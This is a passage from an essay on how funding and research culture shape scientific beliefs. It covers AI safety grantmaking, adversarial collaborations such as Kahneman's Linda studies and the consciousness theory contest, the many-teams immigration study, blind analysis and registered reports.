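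Funding can be concentrated even within technical safety. An analysis on LessWrong, cited by Longterm Wiki, found that 68% of the $28 million in technical grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. That left about $9 million for all other technical agendas combined.

Applicants whose ideas don't fit any funder's stated priorities have few funders to apply to. Manifund marks only six of the 13 funders as open to general applications, and those six account for about 8% of the money expected in 2026. Most of the rest goes to projects that funders find themselves or that answer a specific call. This favours people the funders' staff already know.

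### Career advice, forums, prizes and fellowships

People usually encounter the field's ideas before they apply for a grant. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, traces how the community's core ideas spread through career advice, research papers, forums, forecasting and prizes. An epistemic culture is the practices a community uses to produce knowledge and decide what to trust.

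Career advice can steer people when changing direction is easiest. An adviser who thinks AI is the most important problem will suggest it to a student who might otherwise have studied something else. The size of this effect is hard to measure because advisers also attract students who already share their concerns.

Researchers without a university post can earn a reputation on forums, which may later help them get funding. The organisation that runs the forum LessWrong also runs Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and several of the forum's best-known writers. A newcomer who wants a grant therefore has a reason to learn what these evaluators find convincing.

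Prizes offer money for work on a question and leave entrants to find an answer. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for example, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Those prizes could not have caused the research they rewarded, though they may encourage more. The fund also awarded grants totaling $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The number of applicants suggests that even modest sums can attract attention to a narrow topic.

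Fellowships combine money, training and contacts, so the effects of each are especially hard to separate. A fellow who adopts a mentor's agenda may have found the mentor's arguments convincing, or may need a reference for the next job. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. A fellow whose mentor, forum and funder all favour the same agenda may not meet anyone with a reason to question it.

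### The case for the funders

Funders can reply that they support these agendas because they think them the most useful. Coefficient Giving believes that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready. If it is right, it should exclude hiring audits from a fund for catastrophic risks. Its support for evaluations also matches O'Brien and colleagues' survey, in which evaluations for dangerous capabilities ranked near the top.

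A funder's agreement with experts is less reassuring if those experts depend on its money. FAR.AI, for instance, receives support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and belongs to a panel that gives non-binding advice on some of that fund's proposed grants. Such advice may well be good, since the people who know most about a small field tend to work in it. But a funder can't treat its grantees' approval as independent evidence that it chose the right agendas.

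Some funders have tried to limit their financial conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving says that by default it gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, so that it won't profit from the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A funder with no financial conflicts can still be wrong about which research matters.

A rich donor can also support work that few others would pay for. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, wants legal speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches. AI companies have little reason to pay for research on how to restrict their own work.

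A single donor is more likely than a committee to fund unpopular work, but several independent donors are better still. If one in five grantmakers likes an unusual proposal, a panel of five that decides by majority vote would fund it about 6% of the time, and a single grantmaker 20% of the time. If five grantmakers had separate budgets and decided independently, at least one would fund it 67% of the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something like this last arrangement when it gives around 40 people roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to award in quick grants.

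Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) accepts much of this point and argues that a wider range of donors would let researchers explore more directions. New donors will help less if they take advice from the same people as existing donors.

A funder can influence what people say as well as what they study. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over public statements by the recipient that the fund called contrary to its values. Funders are entitled to such standards, but withdrawals like this may make other grantees more cautious about what they say, including about the funder's priorities.

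### Whether funding changes what safety researchers believe

No one quoted so far has measured whether funding changes safety researchers' beliefs, and such a study may not exist. Myers measured where scientists applied for funding, and Azoulay and colleagues and Foster and colleagues measured what scientists published. Neither is a measure of belief, because a researcher can change topic for money without changing their opinion of which topic matters most.

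A funder could test whether funding changes researchers' beliefs about agendas. It would ask each applicant for two projects from different agendas, such as interpretability and AI control, and select only applicants whose projects were both worth funding. It would then toss a coin to decide which of each applicant's projects to fund. Before the toss and again two years later, an independent university would ask the researchers in confidence how promising they found each agenda and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. If those funded for interpretability came to rate it higher than those funded for control did, that would show the funding had changed their beliefs.

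Researchers who become more enthusiastic about an agenda after a two-year grant to work on it might be reasonable to do so, because the work teaches them about the subject. To separate learning from incentives, the funder could promise every grantee a second grant of the same size. A random half would have to spend it on the same agenda, while the others could spend it on anything. Both halves would have the same opportunity to learn during the first two years, so if the restricted half became more enthusiastic about their agenda than the other half, the likely reason would be that their future income depended on it.

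The basic comparison would need about 350 researchers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. About 180 would be enough if their earlier ratings correlated at 0.7 with their later ones. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025, many of which would not suit this design, so several funders would probably have to take part. The experiment would also miss people like Joel, who never apply because the call excludes their subject. To include them, the funders could open the call to any kind of harm from AI, but announce it only in randomly selected university departments and survey researchers in all departments.

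## Adversarial collaboration in psychology and consciousness science

Knowing that a grant or a degree shaped someone's view doesn't show whether the view is right. Psychologists and consciousness researchers have tried to find out who is right through adversarial collaborations, in which scientists with opposing views design, run and report a study together. They keep their temperaments, training and career interests, but someone with the opposite leanings has a say in every decision, from what to measure to how to word the conclusions.

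### How the procedure works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, did much to promote the method. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traces his interest to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment that he thought her theory could not explain, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict it. When he got that result, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory.

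He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer when they see a result they don't like. Before an experiment, a scientist reasons forward from the theory, and it is hard to think of the extra assumption that would let the theory survive a bad result. Working backwards from the result afterwards is much easier. People can therefore agree to a test and later reject its outcome, both times in good faith.

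Kahneman later published a protocol with two other psychologists, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig. Its main steps are these:

1. The opponents state what they disagree about. If the dispute is deep, they choose an arbiter whom both sides trust.
2. They agree on a first study. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter writes this down.
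3. The arbiter controls the data, and may also collect them.
4. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
5. They publish one article together. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, to a length agreed beforehand. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

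The extra experiments allow for the 15-point effect because a scientist who explains away an unwelcome result can turn the explanation into a prediction, which both sides then test.

Kahneman thinks that much of the bias in ordinary research comes from scientists choosing experiments likely to support their views. An opponent will push for experiments likely to contradict those views. Publishing every result would stop scientists from hiding bad results, but it would not correct the bias in which experiments they run.

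Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in July 2001. An *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal corrected this claim four months later. Edwin Locke had told them about a similar project he carried out in the 1980s with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about how people respond to goals.

### The Linda problem

The 2001 article grew out of a puzzle about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky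 explained it by saying that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda is more like a feminist bank teller than a typical one.

Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused some of these errors. When a host says "we invited friends and colleagues", the guests include friends who are not colleagues. Someone asked to estimate the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" might likewise count everyone in either group. He tested this in Munich by asking groups of 30 students to consider 1,000 women like Linda. Their average estimates were 132 bank tellers, 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

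*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how the two sides turned this into a joint test. Kahneman agreed that "who are" might remove the effect, so testing that phrase could not distinguish the two theories. The two sides settled on "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward but hard to read as referring to two separate groups. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

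Each student saw only one of the phrases and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda it described. A conjunction effect here means that the average estimate was higher for a combined phrase than for "bank tellers". In two of the experiments, students also made estimates for unrelated "filler" categories, such as high-school teachers. The last row of the table comes from a replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

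| Experiment | Filler categories | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The results of the first experiment favored Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed repeating it without the filler category, and the effect disappeared for "and are" but not for "and", as Hertwig had originally predicted. This completely surprised Kahneman. He suggested that people who see a phrase on its own pay closer attention to its wording, and proposed a third experiment with five fillers and a ranking task. The effect returned for both phrases.

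The two men still disagreed at the end. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the idea that ambiguity caused the effect. Hertwig thought that ambiguity explained the second experiment well, and that the choice of fillers could make the effect appear or vanish. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people do not judge by resemblance.

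The replication casts doubt on both positions. Chandrashekar and colleagues tested 1,032 people online and used no fillers, so their design was closest to the second experiment. The effect was as strong for "and are" as for "and". That counts against Hertwig's explanation, but also against Kahneman's account of why the second experiment's result differed, because people who saw the phrase on its own still made the error. In the replication, a second story, about a bohemian man called James, produced no effect with either phrase, although it had done so in two of the original experiments.

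The second experiment had about 96 students per group, too few for a precise estimate even though both sides had agreed on the test in advance. It put the effect for "and are" at 0.4 points, with a margin of error of nearly six points either way, while the replication found 9.7 points. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, so the change from Ohio students to online workers may also have contributed. Either way, Kahneman and Hertwig had spent much of their discussion explaining a result that did not hold up.

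### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond that. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers set out to explain how both results could be right, with Mellers again acting as the neutral party.

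The two studies measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey with yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt worried for much of the previous day. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, usually three times a day, to mark how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". In his data, each doubling of income went with about the same increase in average happiness.

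The collaborators accepted both findings and looked for a hypothesis consistent with both. They guessed that the plateau was real but applied only to an unhappy minority. To check, they went back to Killingsworth's data and compared how steeply happiness rose below and above $100,000, roughly the old threshold after inflation, at several percentiles of happiness. The 15th percentile, for example, is the level of happiness that 15% of people in an income band fall below.

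At the 15th percentile, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, it hardly changed (1.33 below and 1.21 above). Among the happiest people, it became steeper above $100,000. These opposite changes roughly cancelled out, so the average had looked like a straight line.

Killingsworth and colleagues could then explain how standard practice in social science had led to a mistake in each earlier study. High earners in the Gallup survey scored 89% of the maximum on the positive questions, so the survey could hardly distinguish happy people from very happy ones. In effect it measured unhappiness, so the plateau Kahneman and Deaton had found was in unhappiness. Killingsworth had plotted only averages in his earlier study, which hid the change in the shape of the distribution.

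This looks like the method at its best, since neither side had to disown its data and the explanation was new to both. But the explanation also made everyone partly right, so none of the collaborators had much reason to attack it. The criticism came from an outsider, Arslan (2024), who points out in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. They also fitted separate lines below and above the threshold without requiring them to meet. For the least happy 15%, the fitted line jumped upwards at $100,000 and then went flat. Nobody had predicted a jump, and the collaborators' article did not mention it.

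When Arslan required the two lines to meet, the change in slope was no longer significant at any of the percentiles discussed. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight line. If happiness did level off, it seemed to do so only above $200,000, an income fewer than one in ten participants reported. Arslan did not have the raw phone reports, so a fuller analysis might still find a plateau. For now, the reconciliation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has weaker support than its authors believed.

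The stakes in this dispute were also modest. The correlation with income in Killingsworth's data is 0.09, so income explains less than 1% of the variance in average happiness. Deaton did not take part, and the article warns readers not to assume that he endorses its conclusions.

### Two theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have used the method on a much larger scale. Kahneman says the Templeton Foundation is spending $20 million on five collaborations that test theories of consciousness. In the best known, the Cogitate Consortium compared global neuronal workspace theory with integrated information theory.

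According to workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think the relevant network lies mainly towards the back of the cortex.

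*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which came out before the results, describes the study's design. Leading supporters of both theories co-wrote it, including Stanislas Dehaene for global neuronal workspace and Giulio Tononi for integrated information. The team preregistered its predictions, publicly recording them in advance along with what would count as a pass or a failure.

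*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Teams with no stake in either theory recorded the participants' brain activity, using fMRI scanners for 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head for 102, and electrodes already implanted in the brain for 34 epilepsy patients.

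| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The front holds it too | The back is enough | The front held the type of image, but showed little sign of which way it faced |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | The front showed no second burst; some activity at the back lasted |
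| Which areas synchronise? | The front with specialised visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back with one another, throughout | The preregistered measure supported neither |

The missing second burst is the strongest result against workspace theory. When an image disappears, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update with a second burst. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pair of bursts. A lack of sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because those electrodes responded strongly when images appeared, and the same analysis found pairs of bursts at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

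Integrated information theory narrowly passed the agreed test on duration. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that tracked how long the image lasted, and there was no sustained sign of which way the image faced. The theory's clearest failure was the lack of lasting synchrony among areas at the back. This evidence is weaker than that against the second burst, because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most. The team also found brief links between the front and the visual areas, as workspace theory predicts, but it used a second measure of connectivity that it had not preregistered for this purpose.

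Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. In the article, the neutral researchers set out the main challenges to each theory, and the two camps gave their own interpretations in separate supplementary sections. Supporters of workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how scientists measure consciousness.

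Kahneman had predicted something like this. He expected the participants to go back on their promise to take seriously any results that challenged their theories. They had an honourable way to do so from the start, because the core of either theory is hard to test directly and the experiment instead tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist can revise those claims and keep the core. Such a revision is a sensible correction rather than an excuse if the revised theory goes on to make new predictions that succeed.

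A contest between two theories also can't show that either is true. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a looser 2024 count that found more than 200. Some of these share predictions with the two theories being tested, so the failed predictions count against them too.

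The camps have kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Tononi and Christof Koch, another supporter of integrated information theory who took part in the human study.

### The "pseudoscience" letter

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023 at an event in New York. The Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg reports that some researchers were angry at the coverage, which presented integrated information theory as the victor and called it "leading" or "dominant". One of them, Hakwan Lau, began drafting a protest. In September, 124 scholars published a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*.

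The signatories argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. The New York Times (2025) explains that if any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious, and scans of people looking at faces do little to test that. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* adds that the signatories worried about how the theory would affect medicine and ethics if taken seriously, while their critics feared that the accusation of pseudoscience would discredit the whole field.

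The philosopher David Chalmers, one of the consortium's authors, agreed that the theory has many problems. But ScienceAlert quotes him comparing the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute".

The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that the theory's core claims are "untestable even in principle". *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025) replied that the theory has decades of mathematical and experimental work behind it, and described the accusation as a symptom of a crisis in the dominant view that consciousness depends on the computations a brain performs. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) examined the charge from a third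 position and looked for lessons for the field in the clash.

The letter's signatories were right that the experiment didn't test the core of integrated information theory. But the consortium had said much the same about both theories, so the experiment is a poor reason to call only that one pseudoscience. The signatories' stronger argument is that no experiment could ever test the theory's core, and more brain recordings can't settle that.

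The episode also shows that an adversarial collaboration can do little to shape how outsiders interpret its results. Dehaene and Tononi had agreed beforehand on what each result would mean, but the 124 signatories and the journalists who picked a winner had made no such agreement.

### What 29 participants reported

Three well-known cases can't show how adversarial collaborations usually go. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, searched for every published example and contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied. Three of them had been arbiters, and most of the others had been adversaries.

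Isch and colleagues asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% of the participants said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. Few had abandoned a theory, but many said they had learned when their own prediction held and when their opponent's did. One said the two sides had started out mildly confused and ended with "more clarity".

None of the 29 respondents said that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. If most of the projects had produced a clear winner, and losers had been as willing to reply as winners, then several respondents should have been losers who did not admit it. An arbiter of several projects offered a kinder explanation: the results had not justified a complete change of mind because both sides had exaggerated beforehand. Both explanations could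 be true, and the survey can't distinguish between them because it did not compare people's answers with their results.

The participants were mostly glad they had taken part. They generally found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to justify every choice of method to someone who disagreed with it. But most thought the result was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. Serious personal conflict was rare. Of the 29 participants, 27 said they would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances.

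These answers come from people whose projects succeeded. Isch and colleagues searched for published papers, so they could find an abandoned project only by luck. They found one, and nobody from it replied. Participants would seem just as satisfied even if half of all collaborations had collapsed in acrimony. The survey's least reliable finding is that conflict is rare, because conflict is one of the most likely reasons for a project to collapse. Its finding that few people abandon their theories is more reliable, because people who quit a collaboration are unlikely to have been more persuaded than those who stayed.

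The survey also relied on people's memories of what they used to think. A better study would register collaborations when they begin, ask each participant how confident they are in each claim, and ask everyone again at the end, including those who quit. It would also help if other people ran it, because Tetlock and Clark both advocate adversarial collaboration, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped pay for the survey, also funds the consciousness projects.

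### Using language models to set up a collaboration

Much of the extra work in an adversarial collaboration comes before any data exist, when the two sides try to agree on what they are arguing about. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports an attempt to use large language models for some of this work.

People who look at a display of many faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to an ethnic minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the minority faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. The models extracted and organised each side's claims and drafted experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and preregistered two experiments that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the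 participants' communities.

People overestimated the share of minority faces, and they did so even more when the same group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. This is a better outcome than in the Linda case, but there is no way to tell how much the models contributed, because Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare their project with one run without AI. A clear result on a narrow question might have brought the camps closer anyway.

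They suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. A list of claims that neither side wrote may seem fairer, but the model's summaries could still be biased towards whichever side had published more of its training text, so each side would need to check the summaries of its own views. To measure the benefit, a journal could take a few dozen disputes between its contributors and randomly assign half to receive a model's help with the design. It could then compare how many disputes in each group led to a publication and how much each side's confidence changed.

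### What a dispute needs before the method can help

An adversarial collaboration needs a question that both sides can answer by measuring something. Hertwig and Kahneman could count people's responses to the phrase "and are". Nobody knows how to measure whether a plant is conscious, and the argument over integrated information theory got worse on that subject after the experiment.

Some disputes also involve preferences that measurements don't address. Kahneman spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, and became close friends. But Klein still enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules leading to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman still enjoyed stories about smug experts failing. Kahneman recalled that his basic tastes in psychology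 were already settled in his early twenties, before graduate school. If he remembered correctly, that fits temperament or early selection better than training.

Both sides must also make predictions that could fail. In each of Kahneman's three experimental collaborations, some of each side's predictions turned out wrong. He found this disappointing at first but later decided it was useful, because neither side was likely to concede anyway and outsiders could see the weaknesses of both theories. A prediction is a weak test if almost any result would satisfy it. The consortium's rule on duration came close to being that weak for integrated information theory, since fewer than 4% of the relevant electrodes were enough for the theory to pass.

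An arbiter helps most with the details of running the collaboration. The arbiters Isch and colleagues questioned had paused heated meetings, negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads and chased people who missed deadlines. One kept herself blind to the experimental conditions until she had analysed the data and written up the results. But an arbiter shares the assumptions that both sides take for granted. Mellers was the neutral party in the income study, but she and the two sides missed the jump at $100,000, which an outsider noticed.

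Finding willing opponents is probably the hardest part of adversarial collaboration. Kahneman once proposed a joint study to two friends who had attacked his work, and they turned him down. One of them thought a controversy would be more interesting. Scientists who suspect that their theory is weak have the most to lose, so the method may be hardest to use on the theories that most need testing. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting a theory's less prominent supporters if its main advocate refuses. Career incentives also discourage these collaborations, since they take more work than ordinary projects and tend to produce more cautious conclusions.

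Mara and Joel could meet these conditions if they chose a small enough question. An arbiter could build 20 hiring models, hide a bias in ten of them, and give all 20 to both researchers. Joel would audit the models' decisions, and Mara would examine their inner workings. Each would predict beforehand how many of the biased models they and the other would identify. The result might well change what they think of each other's methods, but it would not settle whether unfair hiring matters more than models that mislead their testers. Other researchers have tried structured debate on larger forecasts about AI, but those forecasts may take decades to check.

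## Blind analysis, registered reports and many-team studies

Adversarial collaboration needs a willing opponent, but researchers can limit the effect of their own preferences without one, for example by deciding how to analyse their data before they know what the data show. Such methods help because even honest researchers can reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### One dataset, 71 sets of results

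In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. Every team received the same survey data from 31 countries, including answers to six questions on whether governments should provide things like health care and pensions. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had mostly found no effect, then designed their own tests. The organisers promised every team authorship whatever it found, so nobody needed a striking result to publish.

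Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive.

Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses the answers to sort the teams into three groups. In the table, an estimate of 0.014 means that support for welfare rises by 0.014 standard deviations when immigration rises by one standard deviation. The last row shows how other participants rated the teams' methods, on a standardised scale, without seeing the results.

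| | Pro-immigration | Moderate | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Average rating of methods | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The averages were all close to zero, but the groups differed more in their extreme results. Significantly negative results made up 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates and 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

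Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for each team's size, experience, statistical skill and mix of disciplines. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. The larger gap is still small in absolute terms, but it is large compared with the spread of the teams' estimates. It equals a move from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

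Borjas and Breznau attribute 68% of this gap to five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals. That share is probably too high. The five choices produced 58 combinations, and Borjas and Breznau took the average estimate from each combination as its expected result. When only one team used a combination, the expected result was that team's own result. If every team had used a different combination, the five choices would have accounted for the whole gap, whether or not they affected the estimates.

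### The dispute over the researchers' politics

Breznau also led the 2022 study, which concluded that the teams' attitudes did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau say the earlier analysis missed the effect because it adjusted for how the teams designed their tests. If politics affects results by changing those designs, comparing only teams with similar designs will hide its influence. This is a fair point, but even without that adjustment, the 2022 study found no significant correlation between teams' attitudes and their average results.

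Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that the new result depends on a coding error. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams only with others in the same category. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, four teams were alone in their categories, so they had no effect on the comparison. Those teams supplied 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

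In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no reason to correct their conclusions. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which might mean the critics are biased. It might also mean they choose to check studies they already doubt.

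Both sides tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88% of 883 versions, using a looser significance threshold than usual (p < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant positive effect in only three of 84: the published version and two close variants. Neither count settles the dispute, because each side chose which versions to include, and versions that share a doubtful choice are not independent evidence.

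It isn't even obvious which result a supporter of immigration would want. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it will reduce support for welfare.

The study is weak evidence that politics affected the results. It had only nine anti-immigration teams, the unadjusted gap was small, and the larger gap depends on a disputed adjustment. The 1,253 estimates are much better evidence that researchers had enough freedom to reach a conclusion they liked, whether or not they used that freedom.

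### How blind analysis works

Decades ago, Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than their margins of error would predict, as the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recall in *Blind analysis* (2015). One likely reason is that physicists searched hard for mistakes when a result looked wrong and stopped searching when it looked right.

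Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested for this habit among applicants for research jobs at a large economic organisation. In a programming task, a simple mistake produced an expected answer for some applicants and an unexpected one for others, at random. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the answer was unexpected.

This habit can bias results even if every correction is right. Suppose researchers hope for a high number, and half their mistakes raise it and half lower it. If they catch 90% of the mistakes that lower it and 50% of those that raise it, five-sixths of the remaining mistakes will be ones that raise it.

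Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the researchers have made their decisions:

1. A colleague or a computer program alters the data. To hide a physical constant, it might add a secret number to the measurements. To hide which of two drugs works better, it might shuffle the labels that show which patients took which drug.
2. The analysts clean the altered data, decide what to exclude, choose their statistical methods and look for mistakes.
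3. They declare the analysis final.
4. The colleague reveals the real data, and the analysts run the same analysis and publish whatever comes out.

In an early example of blind analysis from the 1930s, the physicist Dunnington hid the result from himself without a colleague's help. He was measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, and the formula included an angle in his apparatus. According to UBC's *Blind Analyses*, he completed the analysis using a nominal angle of 340 degrees, and only then measured the true angle and put it into the formula. He warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

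MacCoun and Perlmutter, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, list motives that distort how people interpret data, including supporting a theory, refuting a competitor and avoiding "odd" results. Blinding works the same way against all of these, so nobody has to find out whether a researcher's preference comes from temperament, training or money. Blinding also lets analysts respond to unexpected problems in the data, which is harder if they have committed to a detailed plan before seeing any.

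Blinding can't remove what analysts already know. The organisers of the immigration study could have shuffled the immigration figures among countries while the teams designed their tests. But a researcher could still have chosen a measure because earlier work showed that yearly arrivals tend to give a more negative answer than the number of foreign-born residents. Blinding also works only if analysts don't look at the real data early, so *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in psychology, assigns the data and the analysis to different people.

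### Accepting a study before the results exist

A blind analysis may still go unpublished if the result is dull. Registered reports address this by having the journal decide whether to publish before the results are known. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* that researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they begin the study. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. The researchers can add analyses they thought of later but must label them as such.

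Psychology journals adopted the registered report format in 2013. A parapsychology journal had used a version of it from 1976 to 1992, but mainstream scientists had not noticed.

Scheel and colleagues, in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

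In *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the comparison, Scheel found that about two-thirds of the registered reports were replications, while none of the ordinary articles were. Among registered reports of original research, 54% had positive results, so the difference in replications seems to explain only about a fifth of the gap in positive results.

Researchers also choose whether to write a registered report, so the comparison is not randomised. Chambers and Tzavella point out that a guarantee of publication may encourage people to test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract people who were already careful. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles. The registered reports again supported fewer hypotheses, but matching can't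 remove unmeasured differences in researchers' habits. A journal could run a better test by randomly choosing which proposals from willing authors to accept in advance.

Even without a comparison group, 96% looks too high. If 90% of psychologists' hypotheses were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, fewer than three-quarters of the results would be positive. Some of the excess may come from counting partial support as positive, as the earlier version did, but unreported failures probably explain much of it.

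### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have longer experience with a simpler safeguard, which is to register a trial publicly and name the primary outcome by which they will judge the treatment. This makes it harder to measure many outcomes and present the most favourable one as the main result, a common route to sponsorship bias.

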